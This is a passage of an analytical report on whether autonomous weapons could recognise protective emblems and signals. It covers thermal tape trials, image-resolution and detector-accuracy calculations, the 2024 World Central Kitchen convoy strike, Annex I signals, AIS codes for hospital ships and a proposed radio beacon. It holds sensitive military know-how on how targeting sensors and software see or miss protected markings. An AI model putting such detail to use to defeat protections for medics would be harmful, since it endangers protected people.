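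Article 5 recommends primer for "infrared instruments", a phrase that covers two very different technologies. Near-infrared devices measure reflected light, and primer changes what the paint reflects. Thermal cameras measure heat, and the cross painted over black primer was as invisible to them as the others. Lighting the emblem doesn't make it visible to a thermal camera either, as the headlight experiment showed. A field hospital could paint its cross over primer and floodlight it all night, as the article suggests, and its roof could still look blank in a thermal image. Only the optional clause on detectable materials could help, and in 1990 nobody had a proven material.

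### Thermal tape, 1993 to 1995

To make the emblem visible to thermal cameras, the ICRC used adhesive tape that reflects thermal radiation well and therefore emits little. Loye, the organisation's technical adviser, reports that the camera records a red cross made of this tape at a different temperature from its white background, and that the tape works best when it faces the sky.

The formula explains why. On a clear night, the sky might look to the camera like a surface at −40 °C. On a roof at 10 °C, white paint with an emissivity of 0.95 would then appear to be at about 8 °C. A cross made of tape with an emissivity of 0.3 (an invented but reasonable figure) would mostly reflect the cold sky and appear to be at about −22 °C, some 30 degrees colder than the paint, although both are at the same temperature. Under thick, low cloud at 5 °C, the tape would appear to be at about 6 °C and the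 paint at nearly 10 °C, a difference of only about 3 degrees. Tape on the side of a vehicle has similarly low contrast in any weather, because it reflects the ground and nearby buildings, which are about as warm as the vehicle.

Trials with the Swiss defence procurement agency in 1993 and 1994 were satisfactory, but the next trial, in March 1995, was not. The ICRC put crosses of 1.3 square metres on a British lifeboat, and a helicopter with an infrared camera flew over it several times by day and night. During the day it rained continuously under thick cloud, the sea gave a uniform thermal image, and the small crosses were difficult to identify. They became slightly easier to see when the cloud lifted in the evening, but Loye still does not call the result very satisfactory.

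On 2 and 3 November 1995 the ICRC tried again on land. It placed four flags with taped crosses, measuring 10, 5, 3 and 2 metres on a side, on the roof of a building. A Swiss army observation aircraft filmed them by day and by night, under a partly cloudy sky without rain. This time the crosses were visible, though size mattered as much as it does to the naked eye. Dew settled on the tape during the night and made the crosses less visible. Water emits thermal radiation about as readily as paint, so even a thin film makes the tape emit more like the paint around it.

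Loye concludes that thermal tape has become essential for medical units wherever armed forces use infrared cameras. The physics supports the idea, but the field evidence is too weak to fully support the conclusion. The successful trial used a dry roof over two days, and the aircrew presumably knew which building to look at. The trial most like an ambulance at work, with a small cross on a moving vehicle in the rain, largely failed. Tape is cheap and much better than paint alone, but a commander could not rely on it in bad weather.

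### How many pixels a cross covers

Contrast is only half of the problem, since the cross also has to be large enough in the image. Suppose a munition has a thermal camera 640 pixels wide with a 10-degree field of view. At a distance of 2 kilometres the image covers

2 × 2,000 m × tan 5° ≈ 350 m

from side to side, which is about 0.55 metres per pixel. A flag 10 metres across then spans about 18 pixels, a 5-metre flag 9 and a 2-metre flag fewer than 4.

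That calculation overstates the emblem's visibility, because the red cross does not fill the cloth. On the 10-metre flag used in 1989, the cross was 7.3 metres wide, with arms 2 metres thick, according to Cauderay.

| Side of flag | Flag, in pixels | Width of the red cross | Cross, in pixels | Thickness of an arm, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 18 | 7.3 m | 13 | 3.7 |
| 5 m | 9 | 3.35 m | 6 | 0.9 |
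| 3 m | 5.5 | 2.0 m | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 2 m | 3.7 | 1.3 m | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The usual standard is the Johnson criteria, which the American engineer John Johnson published in 1958 after testing how well people could make out military targets through image intensifiers. Johnson counted line pairs (one light and one dark stripe) across the target's smallest dimension. A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each pair. For an even chance, an observer needs about one pair (2 pixels) to detect a target, four pairs (8 pixels) to recognise its type, and 6.4 pairs (13 pixels) to identify it exactly.

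By this standard, the cross on the 10-metre flag just reaches the identification threshold at 2 kilometres. The 5-metre flag passes the recognition threshold if we measure the cloth, but its cross, at 6 pixels, does not. The crosses on the two smaller flags pass only the detection threshold, so an observer would notice a spot on the roof but could not tell what it was. Where an arm of the cross is about a pixel thick or less, the camera also averages it with the white around it, which weakens any contrast the tape provides.

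These figures assume the camera looks straight down. From Cauderay's angle of about 20 degrees, a flag lying flat appears only a third as tall, and the cross on the 10-metre flag shrinks to 13 pixels wide and fewer than 5 tall. The criteria also describe human observers looking at vehicles and soldiers. Software looking for a symbol may need more or fewer pixels, so the criteria are only a rough guide to how it will perform.

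The 1989 tests give some support to these numbers. One pixel of this imaginary camera covers roughly a sixtieth of a degree, close to the finest detail a person with normal sight can make out. Cauderay's observers could no longer recognise the 5-metre flag at 3 kilometres, where its cross would cover about 4 of these pixels.

With a longer lens and a 2-degree field of view, the cross on the 2-metre flag would cover 12 pixels at the same distance, but the camera would see a strip only 70 metres wide and might never find the ambulance or anything else. Flying closer also helps. The small cross reaches 8 pixels at about 600 metres, which a munition diving at 50 metres per second covers in 12 seconds. Recognizing the cross at that point is useful only if the weapon keeps checking during its dive and can still turn away.

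### The World Central Kitchen convoy

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone attack hit three vehicles in a World Central Kitchen convoy in central Gaza, one after another, and killed seven people. Officers, rather than an autonomous weapon, chose the targets, but the attack is the best-documented recent case of a roof marking that failed at night.

Photographs of the wrecks show the charity's name and logo on at least one roof. Bellingcat's *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers* says the markings would probably have been visible from above, depending on the optic that tracked the vehicle. The Israeli military's *Conclusion of the Investigation Into the Incident*, published on 5 April 2024, admits that its forces had not identified the vehicles as the charity's, but does not mention the roof markings.

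Israeli investigators found that the drone operators could not see the roof stickers at night. This explanation came out in interviews and then in the *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel’s Response* (2024), which Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, wrote for the Australian government. Larry Lewis and Daphné Richemond-Barak, writing for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy West Point, add that by the Israeli account the drone was using infrared sensors. A sticker at the same temperature as the roof around it would be invisible in a thermal image, as the crosses were in 1989.

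World Central Kitchen (2026) rejects the Israeli account, insisting in a statement of 19 August 2026 that the military had "full visual clarity on our clearly marked humanitarian vehicles". Both sides could be partly right, since a thermal camera can show a car sharply without showing the lettering on it. The finding about the stickers comes from the army that fired the missiles, but it is physically plausible. Binskin, who watched 90 minutes of unedited drone footage without sound, repeats the finding without disputing it.

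American forces had already had this problem with their own troops in Iraq. Lewis and Richemond-Barak note that pilots attacked friendly vehicles because the orange panels on them did not show up on infrared sensors. Pilots without infrared sensors attacked other units that carried infrared markers. The lesson was to use both kinds of marking, and Lewis and Richemond-Barak propose the same for aid vehicles, either by combining colour and infrared-reflective material in a single marking or by placing a cheap infrared beacon beside the marking.

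It is unclear whether aid vehicles in Gaza ever received thermal markings. None of the changes that the Israeli military described to Binskin concerned markings. They were tighter approval of strikes, briefings for troops by senior officers, and a joint cell to coordinate with aid groups. Binskin's report mentions "day and night visual markers" only among its recommendations for further measures.

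Better markings would have addressed only one of several failures. The charity had given the military its route, vehicles and staff in advance, but according to DFAT the details never reached the brigade or the drone operators. A local guard on one of the aid trucks fired into the air, and the brigade's officers took this as a sign that Hamas was hijacking the convoy. Later an operator mistakenly thought he saw a driver put a gun into one of the charity's vehicles. The liaison office could not talk to the convoy in real time. After the first missile, survivors moved to the second vehicle and then to the third. The officers struck each vehicle in turn within about four minutes without identifying the occupants again, which broke the military's own rules.

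The chief of staff dismissed two officers and reprimanded three. In August 2026, military prosecutors closed the case without a criminal investigation (Ben Kimon and Crissy, 2026, *IDF orders criminal probes into Hind Rajab and Rafah paramedic killings*). According to The Jerusalem Post, the chief military prosecutor accepted that the process had failed seriously but saw no reasonable suspicion of a crime.

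A Guardian investigation published the following month, and republished in the Irish Examiner as *‘Guilt by association’*, makes it doubtful that a visible logo would have saved the convoy. Nochi Mendel, the reserve colonel who ordered the strikes, told the reporters that the aid workers had become targets by mixing with armed men whom his unit assumed, without grounds, to be Hamas. Another officer familiar with the case guessed that 99 per cent of the time the first missile would have been fired anyway. Mendel's superiors had also refused an earlier request to strike the vehicles at the warehouse because they were too close to the aid convoy, so his unit knew the vehicles were connected with aid. A logo in thermal tape might have made someone hesitate, but Mendel said that, faced with the same event again, he "would do exactly the same thing".

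## Training and testing software to recognise an emblem

Once the sensor has recorded a visible cross, software has to find it in the image and label it correctly. The chance that it does is *r* in the four-step chain. No developer seems to have published a figure for *r* for any protective emblem on any military system. The closest evidence comes from tests on other small objects in drone images, such as cars and pedestrians. In those tests, detectors small enough to run on a munition miss a large share of the objects.

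### Collecting and labelling images

A modern detector is a neural network, a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, people draw a box around every object of interest in thousands of images and label each box, for example as "truck" or "red cross". The network predicts boxes and labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to bring the predictions closer to the human ones. After perhaps a hundred passes through the collection, the developers test the network on images they held back from training.

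Aerial images of emblems are probably scarce. Most photographs of ambulances show clean vehicles from ground level in daylight, and footage from the Ukrainian front is unlikely to contain many crosses because so many medics have covered theirs. Developers can fill the gap with computer-generated images. Athena AI's *Athena Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 product sheet from an Australian maker of military vision software, advertises this kind of training. Software can render a cross at any angle and in any weather, but it may render mud and glare inaccurately. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) warns that simulations generally cannot replicate the real world, even for simple tasks, and can bias the algorithms trained in them.

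Labelling choices affect test results. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) compared public collections of thermal footage and found that some include blurred or half-hidden targets while others leave them out. If the people labelling emblems skip every cross they can barely make out, the network learns to treat such crosses as background. If such crosses are also unlabelled in the test images, failures to detect them are not counted as misses, and the detector looks better than it is.

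Networks also learn to use anything that happens to separate the labelled examples from the rest. Text that a camera prints over its own picture can become a misleading cue, as Lenhard and colleagues note. If nearly every cross in the training images is on a white van, the network may learn to report white vans and miss the crosses on green army ambulances. Developers can check for this by digitally erasing the cross from some test images. If the confidence score hardly falls, the network was responding to something else. The legal scholar Hughes worries about this kind of system, which appears to work as intended when it does not.

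### What makes emblems hard

A cross needs to cover enough pixels to be recognised, but many small detectors shrink the camera's image to 640 pixels across before processing it. A cross 12 pixels wide in an image 3,840 pixels across is then only two pixels wide. The network condenses the image further. YOLO is the most widely used family of small detectors, and the finest grid in a standard version has one cell for each block of 8 by 8 pixels (Bellec, 2026, *DroneScan-YOLO*). A cross 8 pixels wide may therefore fall within a single cell and lose almost all of its shape.

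One remedy is to cut the picture into tiles and process each at full resolution. A frame of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels needs 24 tiles, so processing takes about 24 times as long, which may be too long for a munition in a dive.

The emblem itself also varies. Mud can cover one arm of a cross, a flag hanging in folds may show only a red stripe, and a cross looks squashed from a low angle. The treaties prescribe a red cross on white but no exact proportions or shade of red, and a red crescent may open to the left or the right. This freedom makes it easier for a medic to paint an emblem but gives the software more variations to learn.

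Many other signs look similar to the emblems. Pharmacy crosses are usually green, but some are red. England's flag is a red cross on white with arms that reach the edges, and the Turkish and Tunisian flags both contain crescents. The warning labels on chemical containers are white diamonds with red frames, much like the red crystal. In a grey thermal image, colour can't distinguish the emblem from any of these signs that are visible. Developers also have to collect images of these signs and label them as non-emblems, because a detector trained without pharmacy signs may well report one as a red cross.

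The hundreds of aid logos are even harder to recognise. Many consist mostly of lettering, and a small charity can adopt a new one at any time. A detector could have a general label for "aid logo", but such varied designs probably have too little in common for a small network to learn.

### Systems trained on emblems

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of an open-source detector, Faster R-CNN, on video of a mobile military hospital. The detector drew boxes around the tents and trucks and around the red crosses on them. When the box for a cross lay inside the box for a tent, simple software could assign the cross to that tent. The paper prints successful examples but does not count misses or false detections. It therefore shows only that a detector can recognise a red cross in favourable conditions, which is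 unsurprising.

Athena AI, decision-support software that marks objects on a soldier's screen, is the best-documented product with emblem labels. In *Athena AI helps soldiers on the battlefield identify protected targets* (Bradley, 2021), the developer, Stephen Bornstein, gave "That person's got a Red Cross" as an example of the software's output. He also said his team checks one network's results against a second network. That helps only if the two make different mistakes, and networks trained on the same images often miss the same things.

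Two years later Christine Boshuijzen-Van Burken, who studies military ethics at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, said in *Gunning for an edge* (McLaughlin, 2023) that Athena could detect protected symbols such as the red cross and red crescent. The software can also tell whether people are lying down or have their hands raised. Neither article mentions the red crystal.

None of these accounts includes figures for how often Athena finds a cross. The product sheet names two independent reviewers, Australia's defence science agency and Deakin University, but gives no results. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-Van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment on how Athena-style labels affect officer cadets. The researchers added the labels to the video themselves and made some deliberately wrong, so the experiment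 does not measure the software's accuracy either. A company may have good reasons to keep its error rates from an enemy, but medics who don't know those rates cannot judge whether showing a cross to such a system would help them.

### What small detectors achieve

Many researchers test aerial detectors on VisDrone, a public collection of drone images from 14 Chinese cities. About 68 per cent of its objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. A standard YOLO network with about 10 million weights found 37 per cent of the objects, and Bellec's modified version found 52 per cent. The modification reduced the share of pedestrians missed from 62 to 37 per cent.

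These figures probably make the new network look a little better than it is. Bellec doubled the image resolution, trained the new network for twice as many passes as the old one, and tuned its final settings on the same images he used to report the results. He also measured its speed on a powerful laptop graphics processor, which few cheap munitions could carry.

Smaller networks do worse. In *Edge-Constrained UAV Small-Object Detection*, Lei, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested networks with fewer than a million weights. In the images most crowded with small objects, the basic version found 18 per cent of those objects, and a version with a finer grid found 22 per cent.

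Thermal results are not much better. Lenhard and colleagues trained YOLO networks to find flying drones in thermal footage, and their best set-up missed more than 40 per cent of them. The choice of training images mattered more than the size or generation of the network. The networks were especially likely to miss a drone that was very small, had city buildings behind it, or had the same apparent temperature as its background. At night, a cross painted on a roof almost always has the same apparent temperature as the roof around it.

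Using a colour camera and a thermal camera together can help, because each works in conditions where the other fails. But the cameras are in slightly different positions, so a person only a few pixels tall appears in different places in the two images. *MQCODet* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates this shift, corrects it, and then gives more weight to whichever camera is more reliable in each part of the scene. The network runs in real time on a small onboard computer. An emblem detector could use the thermal image to find the vehicle and, if there is enough light, the colour image to read the cross.

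None of these percentages is an estimate of how well software would detect emblems. A red cross is a simpler shape than a bicycle in a crowd, its designers meant it to stand out, and a diving munition gets closer to its target than a traffic drone does. A dedicated emblem detector might do far better than 52 per cent, but someone would have to demonstrate this.

Large multimodal models, which accept both images and text, could probably use their broad knowledge of the world to work out that a cross above a shop door belongs to a pharmacy. However, they typically run on racks of processors in a data centre. A munition can't carry that hardware, and it can't rely on a radio link to it if the enemy is jamming the frequency. Armies could still use these models before launch to label training images or to check a list of planned targets for hospitals.

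Between these extremes are detectors built on transformers, the type of network used in most large models. A survey cited in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) found that they consistently beat older designs on small objects but needed too much computing for real-time use on drones. That limit no longer applies to some designs, since Li and colleagues' network contains a transformer. Ukraine's arms industry has chosen to train small models on small sets of images, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. These models run on cheap chips, and companies can retrain them quickly.

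To fit a network on such a chip, engineers usually store its weights less precisely, which can change the network's output. Testers therefore need to check the compressed version on the chip that will fly. Published research often doesn't do this. For example, *Decoupling Ego-Motion from Target Dynamics via Dual-Interval Motion Cues for UAV Detection* (2026) reports accuracy and speed from different set-ups. It measured accuracy on a desktop graphics processor and speed on a small Nvidia computer, where the software stored numbers less precisely.

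### Combining successive frames

A munition's camera takes many pictures of the same vehicle, so software that misses an emblem in one frame may still detect it in another. *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision* (2026) describes ByteTrack, a method that links detections from frame to frame and keeps nearly all of them, including those with low confidence scores. A similar method could treat a faint cross that keeps appearing in the same place on a vehicle as an emblem, even if no single frame is convincing.

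Suppose a detector finds a cross in 60 per cent of frames and wrongly reports one in 1 per cent. If each frame were independent, the chance of at least one detection in five frames would be

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99 per cent

The chance of at least one false report would also rise, to about 5 per cent. Requiring a detection in three frames out of five would almost eliminate false reports, but the system would then find only 68 per cent of the real crosses.

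In practice the frames are far from independent, because mud that hides the cross in one frame also hides it in the next. Checking multiple frames helps mainly because the cross changes in size and angle as the munition approaches, provided the weapon keeps checking during its dive.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose an army's munitions encounter 1,000 armoured vehicles. Twenty are ambulances with visible crosses, and the other 980 are lawful targets. The detector finds 95 per cent of the marked vehicles and wrongly reports a cross on 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore recognises 19 ambulances, misses one and causes about ten false vetoes (980 × 0.01 = 9.8). About a third of its reports of a cross are wrong, despite the 1 per cent error rate on unmarked vehicles, because those vehicles are so much more common.

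The operators can change this balance by moving the threshold, the confidence score above which the detector reports an emblem. The rates in this table are invented, but real detectors have the same kind of trade-off.

| Threshold | Marked vehicles found | Others wrongly flagged | Ambulances missed | False vetoes | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80% | 0.1% | 4 | 1 | 94% |
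| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 1 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 99% | 5% | 0.2 | 49 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 20% | 0.02 | 196 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 saves three ambulances and adds about nine false vetoes, or three per ambulance. Going from 0.5 to 0.3 adds about 49 false vetoes for each ambulance saved, and going from 0.3 to 0.1 adds about 800. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and both kinds of error can kill people, since a troop carrier that escapes may go on to fight.

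Researchers usually avoid this decision by choosing the threshold with the best F1 score, a measure that combines the share of objects found with the share of reports that are correct. For Bellec's network, that threshold was 0.265. F1 gives the two shares equal weight, which is reasonable for counting cars, but an army that used it for ambulances would be deciding how much risk to medics to accept without discussing it.

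A confidence score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance of a cross only if testers have checked a large number of reports with that score, in similar conditions, and found nine in ten to be correct. The ICRC makes a related point about self-driving cars, that if the software labels something "89% stop sign", it is unclear how reliable that makes the car or how high the figure ought to be.

### How many tests are enough?

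A commander might reasonably want a miss rate below 1 in 1,000. To see what it takes to demonstrate that, suppose the true miss rate is *p* and testers run *n* independent trials, each with a genuine marking. The chance that they see no misses at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When software recognises the emblem in all *n* trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its miss rate is the rate above which such a run would happen less than one time in twenty.

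A stricter standard requires many more trials without a miss. It takes 59 to show a miss rate below 5 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and about 3,000 for 1 in 1,000. If the software misses once in those 3,000, the testers can only show a rate below about 1 in 630, and they would need about 4,700 trials in total, with no further misses, to show 1 in 1,000. In the example above, only one vehicle in 50 carried a cross, so the testers would have to stage most of the encounters, because seeing 3,000 marked vehicles by chance would take about 150,000 observations.

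Three thousand video frames of one ambulance on one road amount to little more than a single trial, though a camera running at 25 frames a second produces that many in two minutes. VisDrone's video collection has 2,846 validation frames, close to the number needed, but they come from only seven sequences.

Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If each test run contributes *m* frames, and the results within a run have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of trials is

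*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 100 runs of 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.8 between frames in the same run, the 3,000 frames are equivalent to about 124 independent trials. If the software missed no emblems, the test would show only that the miss rate is below about 2.4 per cent, or 1 in 41.

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, and no formula can correct for unfamiliar terrain. Thus 3,000 error-free trials in a dry Australian summer provide very little evidence of how the software would perform in snow in Kharkiv. Lei and colleagues took networks trained on VisDrone and tested them on AU-AIR, a collection of drone images of traffic. Average precision, an overall accuracy score between 0 and 1, was only about 0.02, compared with 0.06 on VisDrone, even though the objects in AU-AIR are mostly larger, which should have made the task easier. Retraining with 30 per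 cent of AU-AIR's training data raised the score to about 0.06. The researchers also used a lower image resolution for AU-AIR, which may explain part of the initial drop.

Testers can run separate trials for each set of conditions, but the number of trials grows quickly. Testing three emblems by day and by night, on dry and wet roofs, involves 12 combinations and requires 36,000 error-free trials in total. Even then, as the ICRC points out, testers cannot try every possible input or know what percentage of the possible outcomes they have covered. The quick retraining that CSIS describes adds to the work, because earlier test results don't carry over to the retrained network.

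### A proposal for pass/fail tests

*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an April 2026 article on the US law and national security website Just Security, proposed making emblem recognition a formal requirement. The US Defense Department's test office would run pass/fail tests checking that targeting algorithms do not recommend strikes when a protective emblem is present. Before using a system, the regional commander would have to sign a statement that testers had validated it for local conditions and for the aid organisations working there. The ICRC, possibly with OCHA, would set up a working group on shared training data and standards.

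The basic idea predates the new article. Galliott and Scholz had already asked why a weapon's seeker could not recognise a red cross and abort the strike, and they wanted tests that could inform the standards for reviewing new weapons. CNA, an American research organisation, suggested using machine learning to alert operators to a protective symbol they had missed. The new article adds an account of who should do the testing and when.

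The article claims that emblems and aid logos "appear to be absent from training sets" for military models, or that these models treat them as background noise. It names no dataset and quotes nobody who has examined one. Its argument is that battlefield data consist mostly of combat and lawful targets, which is plausible but indirect evidence. Armed forces keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

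The public dataset VisDrone offers a little support for the claim. It labels ten kinds of object, including vans, trucks and awning-tricycles, but not ambulances or emblems, so a detector trained only on those labels would treat a red cross as background. The claim is not true of every military system, since Athena AI has emblem labels. It may well be true of many American systems, but the article does not establish this.

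The article's statement that the Defense Department has no specific requirement for targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian actors is more credible, since it is a claim about policy. The article then attributes the failure to test for emblems to gaps in the training data, but testers could show a detector a red cross whether or not its developers had trained it on one. The opening examples are also weak evidence. Two of them are strikes on cars, in Kabul and southern Lebanon, that people had loaded with water containers, and the article mentions no emblem on either car. It also concedes that outsiders cannot know how those targets were selected.

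The proposal is still good, and it doesn't depend on the claim about training sets. If American systems already recognise emblems, they should pass the test easily. But the test needs a defined pass mark, because 59 trials without an error would give an ambulance crew much less assurance than 3,000. It also needs a limit on false vetoes, because software that never recommends a strike would otherwise pass.

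Shared training data would help with the shortage of aerial images and could give every army the same labelling rules. The working group would need to hold back part of the collection for testing, because a detector trained on the test images will do well on them even if it does poorly on new ones. It would also need to decide who may have the rest, because the same images could be used to train a detector to target ambulances.

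## Lights, transponders and radio beacons as protective signals

Annex I of Additional Protocol I allows medical units to use distinctive signals in addition to a painted cross. Engineers in Hamburg have proposed a more ambitious system for autonomous weapons.

### The signals in Annex I

A medical unit that sends no distinctive signal keeps its protection. Under Article 6 of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office text, medical units and transports "may" use the signals. The ICRC's *Draft additional protocols*, from which governments negotiated the 1977 treaty, had put them under the heading "Optional use".

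| Signal | What the medical transport sends | Who can receive it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue light | 60 to 100 blue flashes a minute | Anyone in line of sight, including a colour camera | Recommended for ships and vehicles; no non-medical aircraft may use it |
| Radio message | An urgency call in English, with identity, position, number of vehicles, route and times | Anyone listening on the published frequency | Optional |
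| Radar transponder code | A code, in reply to a radar's query | Aircraft, ships and ground stations with the right kind of radar | Optional; the other side must know the code |
| Underwater sound | The letters YYY and the ship's call sign in Morse, at about 5 kHz | Submarines | Optional; the user must announce it beforehand |

The flashing blue light is the only one of these signals in everyday use, since ambulances in many countries already carry it. The annex defines the shade of blue by three lines on a standard colour chart, so software with a colour camera could check both the colour and the flash rate. Measuring the rate would take about three flashes, or 1.2 to 2 seconds. A thermal camera doesn't detect the light, and an image intensifier shows it without its colour. Unless the warring parties agree to reserve flashing blue lights for medical vehicles, police cars and fire engines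 may use them too, so software could use the light only to identify some kind of emergency vehicle.

Sweden rejected the rule on lights in 1993, partly because blue glass domes had shattered in Swedish field experiments. A blue dome absorbs more heat from its lamp than domes of the usual colours, while the air at high altitude chills it from outside. LEDs, which produce blue light without a coloured dome, have probably removed this problem. Sweden's other objection still matters, because almost no country has aircraft reserved for the wounded. Armed forces requisition ordinary aircraft when they need them, and would have to change all the lamps.

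The radio message begins with an urgency call, which by voice is "pan-pan" three times followed by "medical", pronounced as in French. People can understand it easily, but a munition would need a radio receiver and speech recognition to use it. Sweden rejected this rule too, because it feared that the messages would block emergency frequencies. There is little public evidence that ambulance crews use the message near a front line. They have good reason not to, because it discloses their position and intended route to anyone listening, and a Ukrainian medic has complained that the word "evacuation" on the radio brings drones.

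Sweden considered a transponder safer than a radio message. A ground station, ship or aircraft with secondary surveillance radar sends a query, and the transponder on the medical aircraft answers with its code. Airliners identify themselves to air traffic control in the same way. Transponders suit requisitioned aircraft because a pilot can set a new code in seconds. The annex leaves the parties to a conflict, or one of them alone, to choose a medical code and notify the others, so there is no single worldwide code. A weapon could act on the code only if it carried the equipment to send the query and someone had loaded the current code before launch.

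Road ambulances are the medical transports with the least provision for protective signals. Article 9 allows warring parties to set up a similar electronic system for medical vehicles, but only by special agreement. The title of the ICRC's 1995 manual on technical identification lists hospital ships, rescue craft and medical aircraft but no land vehicles.

### Hospital ships and automatic identification

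White paint and dark red crosses protect a hospital ship only if the attacker is close enough to see them. Demeyere, Henckaerts and colleagues (2016), in *The updated ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention*, doubt that these markings are still enough against submarines and long-range weapons. The Second Geneva Convention, which covers war at sea, encourages the parties to a conflict to agree on the "most modern methods" of identifying hospital ships. Demeyere and colleagues see no reason why such agreements could not also cover coastal rescue boats, which far more states have.

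The obvious candidate for a protective signal is the Automatic Identification System (AIS), with which ships broadcast their identity, position and course to avoid collisions. Annex I does not mention AIS, whose first technical standard dates from 1998. But Article 11 lets medical transports use the codes of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, and this permission seems to include AIS. The AIS ship types listed by the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center include code 58 for medical transports under the Geneva Conventions and code 59 for ships and aircraft of states that are not parties to the conflict.

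A hospital ship may therefore identify itself by AIS, but neither the Convention nor Annex I requires it to. Civil safety rules make AIS compulsory for large merchant ships but exempt government ships on non-commercial service, a category that includes most hospital ships. The Convention forbids hospital ships to use secret codes, but this does not rule out AIS, because its broadcasts are open to everyone. Demeyere and colleagues also see a trend towards accepting encrypted satellite links.

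The timing of the broadcasts is a bigger problem. Under the current standard, ITU's *Technical characteristics for VHF automatic identification system using time division multiple access* (2026), a large ship under way sends its position every 2 to 10 seconds. It sends the message containing its ship-type code only every six minutes, when the data in the message change, or when another station requests it.

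A missile might not be in range for that long. Radio signals at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth blocks them beyond a distance of about

*d* ≈ 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) km

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With the ship's antenna at 30 metres and a missile flying at 50 metres, *d* is about 52 kilometres. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers that in roughly three and a half minutes. Even with perfect reception, there are about four chances in ten that it would arrive before the ship next broadcast its type.

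The position messages offer a way around this problem because each one includes the ship's nine-digit identity number. States must already notify the enemy of a hospital ship's name and description before they use it. If they included the number in that notice, the attacker could load it into the missile, which would then need only one position message to recognise the ship. This would cost little, but the missile would still need an AIS receiver and a rule in its software, and a false broadcast is easy to make.

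### The Hamburg beacon

No agreed signalling system exists for hospitals on land. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes one that would be detectable in several parts of the spectrum, so that weapons with different sensors could all find it. Most of the team work at the German armed forces university in Hamburg. The German defence ministry funded a fuller version, *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024), published in the ICRC's law journal. Both papers describe a concept, with no prototype or field trial.

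For a fixed site such as a hospital, the 2024 design works in five steps:

1. A radar beacon at the hospital constantly transmits the hospital's position and a secure code.
2. The weapon receives the signal and uses satellite navigation to calculate its own position relative to the hospital.
3. It sends a query to a database to check that a protected site is on record at that position and that the code is authentic.
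4. It sends a radio query to an identification tag at the hospital and waits for the reply.
5. When the reply arrives, the weapon stops its attack and flies out of the protected zone.

The tag in the fourth step uses radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology in warehouse labels and door passes. A passive tag has no battery and draws the energy for its reply from the incoming query. An active tag has its own power source and a longer range.

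The 2023 version of the beacon did not transmit a code, and the weapon had to calculate the beacon's position from the signal. This is difficult because a simple receiver cannot measure a transmitter's direction or distance. If the beacon transmits its position, the weapon no longer has to calculate it, but a false position also becomes easy to send, which is presumably why the code and the database became more important. The code would probably rely on digital certificates, which may be too large for some tags.

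Hinck and colleagues argue that combining several signals provides redundancy, so that bad weather or a failure in one band does not leave the hospital unprotected. The sequence doesn't provide this redundancy, because every step has to succeed and the probabilities multiply, as in the four-step chain. If the beacon and the tag each worked 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other, a weapon that accepted either one alone would recognise the hospital 99 per cent of the time. However, an impostor would then have to fake only one signal.

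### The claimed ranges

Both versions include a table of approximate ranges. Hinck and colleagues warn that weather, antennas and transmitter power can change these ranges greatly.

| Technology | 2023 preprint | 2024 article |
|---|---|---|
| Radio below 300 MHz, including AIS | Not listed | 10 to 1,000 km |
| L-band (1 to 2 GHz) | 1,000 km | 1,000 km |
| X-band (8 to 12 GHz) | 100 km | 100 km |
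| Microwave and radar in general (1 to 100 GHz) | 100 km | 1 to 100 km |
| RFID tag | Metres, or 2 km | Metres, or kilometres |
| Wi-Fi | 100 m | 100 m |
| Infrared | 100 m | 100 m |
| Visible light, thermal camera | Kilometres | Kilometres |
| Painted signs, night-vision devices | 100 m | 100 m |

The published article mostly repeats the preprint's numbers. Its main changes are that it adds a row for low-frequency radio, widens the range for microwaves, and replaces the tag's "2 kilometres" with "kilometres". The 2-kilometre figure came from engineering research on low-power tags containing a component called a tunnel diode, so it describes a specialised device, not a warehouse label.

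The L-band range of 1,000 kilometres, which the article applies to the military system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones, needs the most caution. For a beacon on a 10-metre mast and a munition flying at 100 metres, the horizon formula gives a range of 54 kilometres. The munition would have to be more than 50 kilometres up to receive the beacon directly from 1,000 kilometres away. A note to the table mentions that a satellite could relay the signal, but this would add another link that can fail.

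Large painted signs can be recognised from further away than the 100 metres given for painted signs. In the ICRC's 1989 tests, people recognised a small armband at that distance and flags on roofs from much further away. In daylight, a large enough flag may be recognisable from as far away as some radio tags can be detected.

### Two seconds or forty

The range of the tag decides how much time the weapon has for the last two steps. A loitering munition closing at 50 metres per second covers 100 metres in

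100 / 50 = 2 seconds

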